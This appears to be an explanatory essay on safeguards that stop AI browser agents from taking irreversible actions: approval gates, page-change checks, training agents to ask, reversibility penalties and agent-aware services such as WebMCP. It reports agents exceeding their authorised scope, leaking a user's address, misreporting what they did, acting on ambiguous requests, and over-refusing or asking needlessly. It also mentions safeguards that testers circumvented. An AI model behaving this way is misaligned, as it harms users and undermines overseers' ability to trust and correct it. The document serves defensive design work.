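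Standing permissions are riskier because users grant them before knowing which actions they will cover. OpenAI keeps permission to visit a website separate from approval of important actions, so choosing "always allow" for a shop's website doesn't authorise the agent to place an order. The equivalent setting in Claude in Chrome lets Claude take many actions on a site without asking, but Claude still has to ask before downloading a file, granting an authorisation or entering potentially sensitive information.

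Muse's permissions can be narrower than either, down to a single transaction. That helps only if the user chooses the narrow option, and Robb chose a broad one. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a better protection for a case like his. ChatGPT asks the user immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. If that check worked as described, Robb would have been asked before the address went to Usman.

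Agents now run with less supervision than they did in Operator's watch mode. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer, though it stops for confirmations. Claude's side panel now starts in automatic mode for many users. In this mode, Claude reviews each action before it runs and blocks what looks unsafe, then either finds another way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking about every step. Anthropic recommends that users stay close or switch to manual mode for tasks involving money, important files or messages sent in their name, where an unsupervised mistake would do the most harm. Users can also choose "Skip all approvals", which turns off the automatic check.

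The documentation often leaves unclear which part of the system enforces a rule. OpenAI's developer guide offers its confirmation policy as text to paste into the agent's instructions, so a developer who does only that relies on the model to stop. Anthropic may enforce its list of banned actions through training, code or both. The difference matters because a model can misread an instruction, as Haiku did.

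Meta's design separates the safeguard from the agent most clearly. A second program, Sentinel, runs on the same machine as Muse but apart from it, and decides whether each proposed action may go ahead, should stop or needs the user's approval. According to PPC Land, Meta claims that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. This is close to what supporters of harness safeguards want, but it depends on Sentinel making the right decisions, and it did not stop the message with Robb's address. ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* cites a Reuters report that Meta delayed the launch after employees found ways around the safeguards in testing. Meta considers the released version safe enough but admits it can still make mistakes.

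### Leaving the dangerous click until last

A harness can also postpone a risky action instead of asking about it. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) does this through tree search. On each page, a model suggests and scores several actions. The software keeps a list of those it hasn't tried, picks one, and returns to an earlier page if that path fails. About 40 per cent of the tasks it completed needed at least one return.

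Going back works only while the agent hasn't changed anything lasting. WebOperator separates temporary state, such as a scroll position or an open menu, from persistent state, such as the server's records and the browser's cookies. It calls an action "destructive" if it changes persistent state and "safe" if it changes only temporary state. Destructive actions are a much wider category than irreversible ones, since they can include putting shoes in a basket, which can be undone.

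The software first predicts from the page whether an action is destructive. It treats button presses and the Enter key as potentially destructive, unless the button has a label such as "back", "search" or "refresh", and assumes that links are safe. After the action, it checks the browser's HTTP requests and treats a POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request as confirmation that the action was destructive. It tries safe actions early and leaves destructive ones until it has better reason to take them.

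WebOperator, using GPT-4o, completed 54.6 per cent of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a shop, a forum and a software-development platform. The best earlier tree-search system using the same model completed 37.2 per cent. These results suggest that caution needn't make an agent less capable, though they don't show what agents can do now, because GPT-4o is an old model.

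It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from postponing destructive actions. Dihan and colleagues added the parts one at a time on a smaller set of 155 tasks. Plain tree search completed 80 tasks, and the total stayed at 80 when they added the handling of destructive actions together with a faster way to return to earlier pages. It rose to 91 when they added the policy for choosing the next action, and to 93 when the system began to rehearse its returns in a separate tab. Recognising destructive actions didn't help until the software used that knowledge to choose actions, but the same policy also affected when the agent decided it had finished, which may account for some of the gain.

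These tests measured completed tasks, so they don't show how many harmful mistakes the design prevents. WebOperator also doesn't ask anyone before it finally clicks. The delay could still help, because an agent that explores the clinic's site before cancelling anything is more likely to notice that the patient has two appointments. The harness can then prompt her with a specific question.

Only about 37 per cent of the actions that WebOperator flagged in advance turned out to be destructive by its own later test. That test relies on the HTTP method, which is only weak evidence of harm, so the true share may be lower. If the harness asked the user about every flag, most of its questions would be unnecessary. A false alarm does little harm if it only makes the agent try something else first. A crude classifier may therefore be good enough for choosing which actions to postpone, even if it would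 interrupt users too often.

### Checking that the page hasn't changed

A model can take 5 to 15 seconds to decide on its next step, and the page can change in that time. An advert may load late and push the button down, so that a click at the old coordinates lands on the advert. Or a user may set a limit of $600 for a ticket, and the price may rise from $500 to $700 after the agent has read it. An approval gate makes this worse, because a person may take far longer than the model to answer.

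Jiang and colleagues designed a check that runs just before the agent clicks. While the model generates its answer, the browser records changes to the page's structure and text, to properties such as whether a button is active, and to the size of visible elements. It ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. The harness clicks only if the browser has recorded no changes by the time the answer arrives. Otherwise, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

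They tested this with an open-source agent framework from OpenAI on nine constructed pages and five real websites. They ran each case ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run went wrong. Without the check, the agent failed in all 14 cases, and a warning in the model's instructions to watch for page changes made no measurable difference. With the check, the agent failed in none, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

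The failed warning is good evidence for putting safeguards in software. The model was told about the danger but still chose its action based on an old view of the page. Code that rechecked the page at the right moment did help, and it required no new training or cooperation from the websites.

The check cut failures from 14 to none by stopping the agent, so the result is weaker evidence of usefulness. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advert, will cause needless pauses. The agent might get little done on a busy news site. A developer could limit the check to the button, the price and the surrounding form, but it might then miss a new delivery date further up the page.

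A gap of about 0.13 seconds also remains between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers close it by letting the agent attach a condition to a click, such as that the button and its label are still the same, and carrying out the click only if the condition holds. This would require changing a few browsers, which is far less work than changing the websites.

The check can detect only changes that show up on the page. If another patient joins the clinic's waiting list while the agent is thinking, the "Confirm" page may look the same. A remote-desktop window has no page structure to watch, so the harness would have to compare screenshots instead.

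### What the harness can't take back

The main objection to relying on the harness is that it cannot undo the commit step. A developer can restore a saved snapshot of the agent's computer after a mistake, which brings back deleted local files, old settings and unsaved drafts. But this does not retrieve a sent email, which is on someone else's server and which the recipient may have read, or reverse the change that the click made to the clinic's database.

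Even WebOperator, which depends on returning to earlier states, doesn't try to undo a destructive action. It treats one as a "point of no return", marks every earlier state as invalid and starts a new search from the current page. If it fails to recognise a destructive action in advance, its rehearsals in a separate tab help keep the search from going wrong, but they can't restore a record the server has deleted.

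According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent runs on a dedicated secure computer with its own browser. Meta could presumably restore that computer to its state before the keyboard sale, but Usman would still know where Robb lives. Restoring a snapshot could also erase the agent's memory of sending a message, and the agent might then send it again. A careful developer would store the record of commit steps where a restoration doesn't affect it.

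The objection is correct, but it is mostly a reason to place the check before the click. A harness can also prepare for some mistakes. For example, Operator's harness could have saved a list of the labelled emails before the agent removed the labels in bulk, and the agent could then have restored them using the mail service's ordinary buttons. This works where the service lets users restore what they removed, so it would help with labels and calendar entries but not with an appointment that another patient has taken.

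The harness can also delay an action. It might wait ten minutes before clicking "Send" on an email, which gives the user time to stop it without having to answer a question first. A delay is unsuitable when waiting could lose the opportunity, as with the last seat on a flight, and it protects only users who are paying attention. The clinic patient didn't read her agent's summary until lunch, so a ten-minute delay would only have postponed the cancellation.

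## The case for training the model to stop

The main argument for training the model itself to stop is that it may recognize consequential buttons that no one has written a rule for. Unless a harness stops at every click, someone has to write rules for which clicks it should hold. Rules work for common labels such as "Buy" and "Delete", but there are far too many less common consequential buttons for anyone to list. A rule that looks for familiar words would let an agent press "Post" in a ledger program without pausing. A model trained on a lot of accounting text may well have learned that posting an entry is permanent, and it can ask the user first.

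The model can also use clues that no rule covers. In the Marketplace chat, the message with Robb's address differed from Muse's harmless replies only in meaning. A harness can pass such judgments to a second model, but that model would need similar training.

An agent also has a reason to ask early. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent builds each step on the previous ones, so an unchecked assumption at step two can shape everything after it. An irreversible action then limits what can still be corrected. At the clinic, the agent assumed that the patient meant the specialist before it reached the "Confirm" button.

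### Teaching a model to ask

Developers can start with demonstrations, from which the model learns to imitate a person doing a task on a computer. OpenAI trained Operator partly this way. Some demonstrations would have to end with a question instead of a click to teach the model caution. In one exchange OpenAI published, Operator selected every email under a label and asked for confirmation before deleting them.

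Imitation works best in situations like the recorded ones, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A score that teaches caution might look like this, with invented numbers:

- 1 point for doing what the user wanted
- minus 0.1 for each question to the user
- minus 5 for an irreversible side effect that the user didn't want

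Let p be the chance that the agent has picked the wrong appointment. If it clicks without asking, its expected score is (1 − p) × 1 − p × 5, or 1 − 6p. If it asks and then cancels the right appointment, it scores 0.9. Asking is therefore better when p is above 1/60, or about 1.7 per cent, and over many attempts the model should learn to ask only then. If asking had no penalty, the model would learn to ask every time.

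The scoring program also has to recognise a proper stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, gives credit for declining a risky action, asking for confirmation, or finishing only the safe parts of a task. An agent gets no credit if it failed only because its environment blocked the action, since it made no judgment about the risk.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that agents are especially likely to destroy data when they tidy up a workspace that people or other agents are also changing. OpenAI therefore trained its agents to undo their own changes after long tasks while leaving simulated user work alone.

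### What a practice copy leaves out

An agent makes many mistakes in training, so it needs a harmless place to make them, such as a copy of a clinic's website with invented patients. The copy would have the calendar, the buttons and the "Cancellation complete" page, but it could easily lack the waiting list, which patients never see. Without a waiting list, nobody else would take a cancelled slot, so after a wrong cancellation the agent could book the slot again and would only miss a point in training.

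With the scores above, the penalty of 5 would never apply. Clicking without asking would earn 1 − p on average, while asking would still earn 0.9, so the model would learn to ask only when p was above 10 per cent. When p was 5 per cent, it would cancel without asking, first on the copy and later at a real clinic. More practice on the same copy would strengthen the habit.

Realistic responses don't solve this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of coding agents in which a simulator imitates the replies of outside tools, so that the agent can't change anything real. When another model tried to tell real records from simulated ones, it was right only 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. A simulated clinic could be just as convincing, but no real stranger would be waiting for a text message. OpenAI met a similar limit when outside testers tried to make Operator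 misbehave. Some used mock websites to avoid real harm, and OpenAI warned that their findings might not capture the worst real-world risks.

Developers can add a waiting list to the copy once they know that clinics have them. They would also have to add restaurant no-show fees, the legal force of a tax return and so on, which is much like listing buttons one by one. Training still has an advantage because the model can generalise. It has read about waiting lists in ordinary text, and practice with a few hundred simulated consequences might teach it to apply such knowledge on unfamiliar sites. It's hard to predict how far this would carry over.

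Training can't teach an agent to tell two cases apart if nothing it can look up differs between them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that any agent is then equally likely in both cases to act before asking its first question. If clinics with and without waiting lists look the same to the agent, training can make it ask at all of them or at none, but not only at those with a waiting list.

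### Penalising changes in what the agent can still do

Researchers worked on side effects before language models could operate a browser. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing what it could still achieve. A designer can't list every side effect to avoid, but an accident such as breaking an expensive machine makes many goals harder to reach, probably including any the designer forgot to mention.

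The method gives the agent a set of extra goals in addition to its main task. For each extra goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

For every extra goal, this compares the agent's prospects after the action with its prospects after doing nothing, and adds up the differences. The agent's reward for the main task, R, then becomes

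R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Scale(s)

Scale(s) is usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units don't matter. The number λ sets how cautious the agent is, and its default value in the experiments was 0.67.

Suppose the clinic agent earns a reward of 1 for cancelling either appointment and has three extra goals. The Q values below are invented.

| | Do nothing | Cancel specialist | Cancel physiotherapy |
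|---|---|---|---|
| See the specialist soon | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| See the physiotherapist soon | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Have Thursday free | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Penalty | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Reward after penalty | 0 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The agent would cancel physiotherapy, although nobody told it which appointment the patient meant. Cancelling the specialist would free up Thursday, which adds to the penalty because the method counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because they wanted the method to penalise an agent that gained options by avoiding a shutdown.

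They tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner from which it could never retrieve it. As few as five random extra goals were enough to prevent side effects. But the setting of λ mattered a lot, and the agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1.

The version that learned purely by trial and error failed a test with an off-switch. It compared the results of each action with those of doing nothing only one step ahead, so the penalty for disabling the switch before a later shutdown was too small. The clinic poses a similar problem because the loss comes six minutes after the wrong cancellation. Immediately after cancelling, an agent that wanted the slot could book it again, so its prospects would hardly change. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing the results several steps ahead, but this requires a model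 of what happens in the meantime, including on the waiting list.

### Learning which steps can be undone

Another approach estimates reversibility directly. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of action a in state s as

φ(s, a) = sup_π P_π(the agent returns to s after taking a)

Here, φ is the highest chance of getting back to s under any way of behaving, π. The action is reversible if φ is 1 and irreversible if φ is 0.

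The exact value is hard to calculate, so they train a neural network on an easier problem. It receives two observations from the same run in random order and guesses which came first. A broken vase always comes after a whole one, but a door may be open before it is shut or shut before it is open. Let ψ(s′, s) be the estimated chance that s comes after s′, given that both occur in the run. If s′ is the state that follows the action, the estimate of reversibility is the average

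φ̄(s, a) = E[ψ(s′, s)]

φ̄ measures how often the old state appears after the new one. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that φ̄ is at least half the chance that the agent's own behaviour will return it to the old state, so an estimate of 0.05 means that chance is at most 10 per cent. The network learns from experience alone, so nobody has to label actions as irreversible.

Developers can penalize the agent by reducing its reward for steps that look hard to reverse, or use software to reject those steps and make the agent choose again. In a small simulated world where walking on grass spoils it, an agent trained with the rejection method never stepped on the grass while learning to reach its goal, though it learned more slowly. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which one bad push of a box can make a level unsolvable, an agent trained with the penalty learned to solve all 1,000 levels in the set.

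On a website, the order of events is a poor guide to reversibility. The receipt always comes after the checkout page, whether or not the shop gives refunds, so the network could rate every purchase as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge the underlying risk that the network may learn the agent's habits instead of how its environment works. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the method's fixed time window misses reversals that take many steps, and that a single threshold works poorly across varied situations. A refund that arrives ten days later would probably fall outside the window. Even if it fell inside, it wouldn't restore the earlier state exactly, and the definition doesn't cover compensable actions.

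Both approaches need adapting for language-model agents, because nobody can calculate Q values for a whole website. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces these values with scores from smaller models or simple checks, which measure how far each action departs from a safe default. In a test on software repair, these weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned. The method works while the agent is running, so it supplements training the model to be cautious.

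### How often trained models ask

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The model asked for confirmation in an average of 92 per cent of the cases that needed it. If the categories were of equal size, it failed to ask in about 49 tasks. In a separate test with artificial examples, Operator refused 94 per cent of the tasks that OpenAI considered too risky, such as bank transactions.

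These figures measure recall, so they don't count needless questions. A model that asked before every click would score 100 per cent. Too much caution can also make a model refuse needlessly. The same document shows that, on a standard test of ordinary chat requests, Operator avoided needless refusals only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had tuned Operator to be especially careful.

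OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 per cent. This is close to the 92 per cent recall, as one would expect if users corrected every mistake they were asked about and the model asked at least as reliably when it was wrong as when it was right. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model that misunderstands a page is more likely both to choose the wrong button and to miss the need to ask. Claude Haiku 4.5 made both kinds of error when it submitted forms because it expected another page.

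OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.4 to follow a written confirmation policy for high-risk actions, along with any rules from the developer, instead of building a single policy into the model as before. The company can now correct the policy without retraining the model. It also introduced a new confirmation test, so later scores aren't comparable with the 92 per cent. OpenAI now counts needless questions as a fault too, and tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its tests for deceptive behaviour because earlier research had found the problem in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

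OpenAI rates GPT-5.4 about level with GPT-5.3-Codex at avoiding accidental data loss, and GPT-5.5 better than both. But when OpenAI replayed parts of its staff's coding sessions, GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on what it could change, or act when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of these cases were minor, and they involved code rather than websites.

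Zhao and colleagues tested current Claude and GPT models on a problem much like the clinic's. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match that name. The study used 16 such tasks and 80 runs per model in each condition. The table shows how often the agents carried out the irreversible action without asking.

| Search result | Earlier agents (up to 36), average | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
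|---|---|---|
| One match, and only one exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |
| One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match and no hint of another | 79% | 93–100% |

This is a big improvement. When the search returned only a count, the new models always opened the second record and then stopped without acting. If the clinic's page lists both appointments, a current model would probably ask which one the patient means, though "I'm feeling better" might lead it to guess. The tests also used simple search functions, but on a real page the second appointment might be out of view.

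The last row shows how much this caution depends on information. When they saw no sign of a second reservation, the new models acted almost as often as when only one existed. The note worked, but it also stopped them in most runs where there was no second reservation. Zhao and colleagues found a similar drawback when they told earlier agents to do only what the user's words authorised. Wrong actions after a count fell from 54 to 9 per cent, but the agents acted less often when there was only one match.

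Making actions reversible didn't solve the problem either. When 13 of the earlier agents had a tool to restore what they cancelled, the ones that had held back became more willing to act. Of the 12 that acted despite a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in no more than half of those runs, and a user who doesn't know about a mistake is unlikely to undo it.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

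In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this could be unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. A user might therefore not have found out about any damage in time to repair it.

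The model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, Jain described safety as a trade-off between respecting limits and continuing to work when a task gets hard. The invented scores show how the two can conflict. If asking a question lost the model 0.6 points instead of 0.1, it would learn to ask only when its chance of error was above 10 per cent, instead of 1.7 per cent. It would finish more tasks without interruption but make more mistakes. OpenAI was still investigating the cause, so it is unknown whether something like this happened to GPT-6.1 Astra.

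The decision shows that trained caution can get worse from one version to the next, even at a company that is trying to improve it, and that a developer can detect the decline before release. Users would get no warning if a developer didn't test for the decline or released the model anyway.

### A tendency without a guarantee

A fair objection to this approach is that training only makes a behaviour more likely. Nobody can inspect a model and confirm that it will always ask, the way a developer can read the harness's code and confirm that it holds every click on a button labelled "Buy". OpenAI warned in its report on Operator that even a perfect test score doesn't guarantee the same performance in real use.

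Trained caution can also fade while the agent is in use. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example in which an agent asks before deleting a file and the user tells it to just do it. The agent then saves a note that this user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". Without the note, the agent took no unsafe action in ten runs of a later task, which was to remove a policy step from a storage system. With the note, it starts that task with a broad permission like Robb's "always allow" setting, except that this user never granted it.

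A rule can guarantee that an agent stops only before the actions the rule describes. A rule that always stops the agent before it clicks "Buy" won't stop it from clicking "Post" or sending a home address in a chat message. If a model asks before 92 per cent of the actions that no rule foresaw, that is far better than no protection, though it may well ask less often on an unfamiliar site than in a developer's test.

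This reply is convincing for unfamiliar buttons whose effects a careful reader could work out. For payments and other actions that developers can name in advance, a fixed rule is more dependable, though a trained model can still catch cases the rule misses. Neither helps much when the page hides the consequence, as with the clinic's waiting list.

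## The case for redesigning services for agents

The clinic's software had the waiting list, so it could have warned the agent that another patient would probably take the slot within minutes, or waited a few hours before texting anyone. The harness and the model could do neither, because only the service has the information about what its button does, and only the service can preview, postpone or reverse the effect on its own records. On this view, services should become agent-aware, meaning that they recognise agents or offer functions designed for them.

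Better information from the service would also improve the other safeguards. In the worked example for the approval gate, the harness had no access to the waiting list, so it had to request approval before every cancellation. If each clinic reported whether anyone was waiting, the harness could request approval only at the one clinic in ten where someone was, and still prevent almost as much harm.

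The model would benefit too. The current models that Zhao and colleagues tested held back once they could see a second matching reservation. If the clinic's reply to a cancellation request also mentioned the physiotherapy appointment, a current model would have a good reason to stop and ask.

### Separating preparation from commitment

The most useful change is probably to split a consequential action into two calls, one that prepares the action and reports what it would do, and another that carries it out. In the case of Instinct's unwanted dinner, suppose the restaurant's page for logged-in customers has fields for the date, time and number of guests, and a "Reserve" button. The no-show fee is in the terms, behind a link, so an agent may book the table without seeing it.

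The restaurant could offer agents two structured tools in place of this form:

| | `prepare_booking` | `confirm_booking` |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Date, time and number of guests | The offer code from `prepare_booking` |
| What the restaurant's software does | Finds a table and holds it for 15 minutes | Checks that the offer is still valid, then books the table |
| Output | An offer code and the terms of the booking | A booking number and the deadline for free cancellation |
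| What the customer owes afterwards | Nothing | The fee, if the party doesn't appear |

For a party of four, `prepare_booking` might return this:

```
{
  "offer": "K7Q2",
  "table": "Friday 20 November, 19:30, 4 guests",
  "charge_now": "£0",
  "no_show_fee": "£100",
  "free_cancellation_until": "Thursday 19 November, 18:00",
  "other_bookings_that_evening": [],
  "offer_expires": "14:25"
}
```

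The call to `confirm_booking` is always the commit step, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether another page will follow. Claude Haiku 4.5 was guessing this when it submitted forms by mistake. The preview also gives the harness the details it needs to put a useful question to the user: "Book a table for four on Friday at 7.30? You'll owe £100 if nobody comes."

When the restaurant's server receives the call to `confirm_booking`, it goes through three steps:

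1. It looks up the offer and rejects it if it has expired, belongs to another customer or has already led to a booking.
2. It compares the offer with the current terms. If the fee has gone up, it returns a new offer instead of booking the table.
3. It creates the booking and marks the offer as used.

A database can run the check and the booking as one operation, so nothing can change between them. Jiang and colleagues' browser check can't guarantee that. At the clinic, a server check would detect if someone joined the waiting list while the patient was deciding.

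Splitting the action doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the preview. An agent could make both calls within a second, and the restaurant couldn't tell whether its customer had approved. The restaurant could email the customer to ask, but an agent with access to the mailbox, as Instinct had, could reply in the customer's place. The approval therefore has to go through a channel that the agent can't use.

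Developers disagree about how finely to divide a task. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for web developers, recommends giving each tool a single function, which fits the two-call design. A developer's *Proposal* for composite tools would instead default to one tool per user intent. Fewer calls give the agent fewer chances to go wrong, but a single tool for "book me a dinner" could easily skip the point where someone should read the terms. The two ideas are compatible if the composite tool stops at the preview. The proposal also includes optional hints about what to do next, which could point the agent to `confirm_booking`.

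### Delays, undo periods and repeated requests

A service can also make the commit step less final. With delayed execution, it accepts the request but waits before acting. Gmail's "Undo send", for example, holds each message for up to 30 seconds so the user can cancel it. With an undo period, the service acts immediately but keeps what it needs to reverse the action, as when a deleted file stays in a recycle bin for 30 days. An undo period would have suited the bulk removal of email labels in OpenAI's tests of Operator, since the mail service holds all the records involved.

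At the clinic, the text message to the next patient caused the loss, so the clinic needed to delay that message. If its software had held the slot until early afternoon, the patient could have read her agent's summary at lunch and taken the appointment back. The harness could have delayed its click instead, but the clinic knows better how long to wait. Waiting a few hours does little harm when the appointment is three days away, but it might leave the slot empty if the appointment is tomorrow morning. Unlike a harness, a service can also reserve something while it waits, such as the last seat on a flight.

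An agent can also repeat a correct action by accident. Suppose it calls `confirm_booking` and the connection drops before the reply arrives. It can't tell whether the restaurant received the request, and trying again might book a second table. To prevent this, the agent can attach a unique code, called an idempotency key, to the request. The server stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of making another booking. Payment companies have used such keys for years to avoid charging a card twice. The restaurant's offer code also prevents double booking, since each offer can lead to only one booking.

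The key does not stop a request that was wrong the first time. It also fails if the agent treats its second attempt as a new request and creates a new key, as the research model that submitted a real government form several times might well have done. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's computer could erase the key too. The preview's list of other bookings would help here by showing the agent that it had already reserved a table for that evening.

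### Giving the agent less access than its user

An agent in a logged-in browser can usually do everything its user can. With restricted delegated access, the service gives the agent its own credential with fewer rights. In OAuth, a common standard for this, the user approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and the service issues a token that works only for those. The clinic patient could let her agent read her appointments and prepare a cancellation, but not confirm it. The clinic's server would then refuse a request from the agent to confirm the cancellation, even if both the model and the harness had made a mistake.

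*Known Security Issues With WebMCP* describes how users can lose control over what an agent can access. In the ordinary Model Context Protocol, users explicitly grant scopes, but in MCP-B, an early implementation that fed into WebMCP, websites decide what access to expose. The document recommends considering a way for users to give an agent less access than they have themselves.

Scopes can be too broad to help, like Robb's standing permission for Muse. A token could carry narrower limits, such as one booking this week with a fee of no more than £50, but the service would have to build support for each kind of limit. The service would also have to keep the agent away from the ordinary page, where the user's session cookie would give the agent full access.

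### How WebMCP works

WebMCP offers a common way for web pages to provide structured tools. Engineers from Google, Microsoft and other companies are developing it in the Web Machine Learning Community Group at W3C, the main standards organisation for the web. Chrome and Edge are running trials. The group's draft report, *WebMCP*, is not a W3C standard or on the formal track to become one.

The restaurant's page could register its second tool with a script like this:

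```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "confirm_booking",
  description: "Book the table in an offer. A no-show fee may apply.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { offer: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["offer"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  async execute({ offer }) { return confirmBooking(offer); }
});
```

The unofficial guide *WebMCP* divides the process into five steps, and the draft supplies further details:

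1. The page registers the tool. The browser rejects it if the description is empty, the name is already in use, or the name is longer than 128 characters or contains forbidden ones. Otherwise it adds the tool to the page's list.
2. The agent asks the browser which tools the page offers. An agent built into the browser may receive the list together with a screenshot and a description of the page.
3. The model chooses a tool and supplies inputs that fit the schema, in this case the offer code K7Q2.
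4. The browser runs the page's own function, `confirmBooking`, inside the page and with the user's login. The function can update the page and send a request to the restaurant's server.
5. The function returns a result, such as the booking number, and the agent continues with the task.

The commit step is inside the function the site's developer wrote. An approval gate can still hold the call before it runs, and a call to `confirm_booking` with a named offer is much easier to interpret than a click at pixel coordinates (512, 742). But the harness receives only the tool's name, description, hints and inputs, which aren't enough to determine what the restaurant's server will do.

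A site can also turn an ordinary HTML form into a tool. According to specification.website's *WebMCP*, the developer adds a name and description to the form, and the browser derives the tool's inputs from the form's fields. Another attribute, `toolautosubmit`, lets the agent submit the form as well as fill it in. Without it, the user has to press the submit button, unless the agent clicks the button as it would on an ordinary page. This safeguard takes little work for a small site, because the developer doesn't have to write any new code for the form.

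### What the draft requires and what it permits

The draft's requirements are mostly technical. Each tool needs a name, a description and a function to run, and the page has to use a secure connection. Its safeguards against irreversible actions are optional.

As of May 2026, the draft had one hint about a tool's effects, `readOnlyHint`, for tools that only read data. Developers have since added `consequentialHint`. Google's security guide on Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends it for "high-stakes or non-reversible actions", such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user to confirm. However, the site may leave the hint out, and the agent may ignore it.

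All the hints are false by default, and specification.website tells developers never to declare one as false, so an agent can't distinguish a tool its author considered harmless from one its author forgot to label. Google's companion guide for agent developers, also on Chrome for Developers (2026), recommends assuming that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise. This rule is sensible, but it puts filling a basket and sending money in the same category.

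`consequentialHint` does little to distinguish recoverable actions from irreversible ones. A shop could correctly set it both for shoes with free returns and for the same shoes in a final sale. Fields such as `no_show_fee` and `free_cancellation_until` in the restaurant's preview would help a harness tell such cases apart, but the restaurant had to invent them.

The group that writes the draft had trouble agreeing on a label. Members compared "reversible", "destructive" and "consequential" at a meeting on 14 May, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). Johann Hofmann said that drafting an email is reversible but sending it is not, then asked about creating a calendar event that invites other people. He suggested a label for actions that other people would notice. This seems promising, since a stranger's reply to a text message made the clinic's cancellation irreversible. The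 members resolved only to identify use cases for hints.

They also disagreed about whether the model or the browser should read the label. Dominic Farolino suggested that a tool's description could warn the model in ordinary words. Hofmann objected that the hint was meant for the browser, which should be able to withhold certain tools from a model it doesn't fully trust. A fixed label lets the browser do this without needing another model to interpret a description. Hofmann's argument is stronger for irreversible actions, because the check on them shouldn't depend on the agent's judgment.

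The draft also allows tools to ask for user confirmation but does not require it. A tool can call `requestUserInteraction()` while it runs, and the page can then show a dialog such as "Confirm this booking?" The May draft had only a placeholder for how browsers should carry out this function. At the May meeting, Brandon Walderman explained that the page handles the whole exchange and the agent receives only the final result. That could make the confirmation harder for an agent to skip, but Benjamin VanderSloot argued that the draft should guarantee that the user will see the dialog. If the browser runs on a company's server, the user may not be looking at the page. Members agreed to work on a design for such cases.

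The draft's security section was also still empty in May, and W3C's privacy and security groups had not finished their reviews in August. For now, a restaurant can follow the draft completely and still register a single `book_table` tool that reserves a table on the first call, without a preview, a hint or a dialog.

### Recognising agents through signed requests

A service may want to apply longer delays or stricter checks only to agents, so it has to recognise them. Web Bot Auth, a method under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses cryptographic signatures for this purpose. An agent company creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a known address on its own website. The process for each request is then roughly as follows:

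1. The agent's software signs parts of the request with the private key, including the name of the website it is visiting and a time limit.
2. It adds the signature to the request, along with the address where the website can find the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. If it matches, the request came from someone who holds the private key.

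Only the holder of a company's private key can produce a valid signature, whereas anyone can type the company's name into the field where a browser identifies itself. A copied signature doesn't work on another website or after the time limit. The website can therefore keep a list of companies it recognises and send their agents to structured tools instead of the ordinary form.

A valid signature shows which company runs the agent, but not what the customer authorised. The restaurant would need a delegated token or the customer's direct approval to know that. Many agents don't sign their requests, so an unsigned request doesn't necessarily come from a person.

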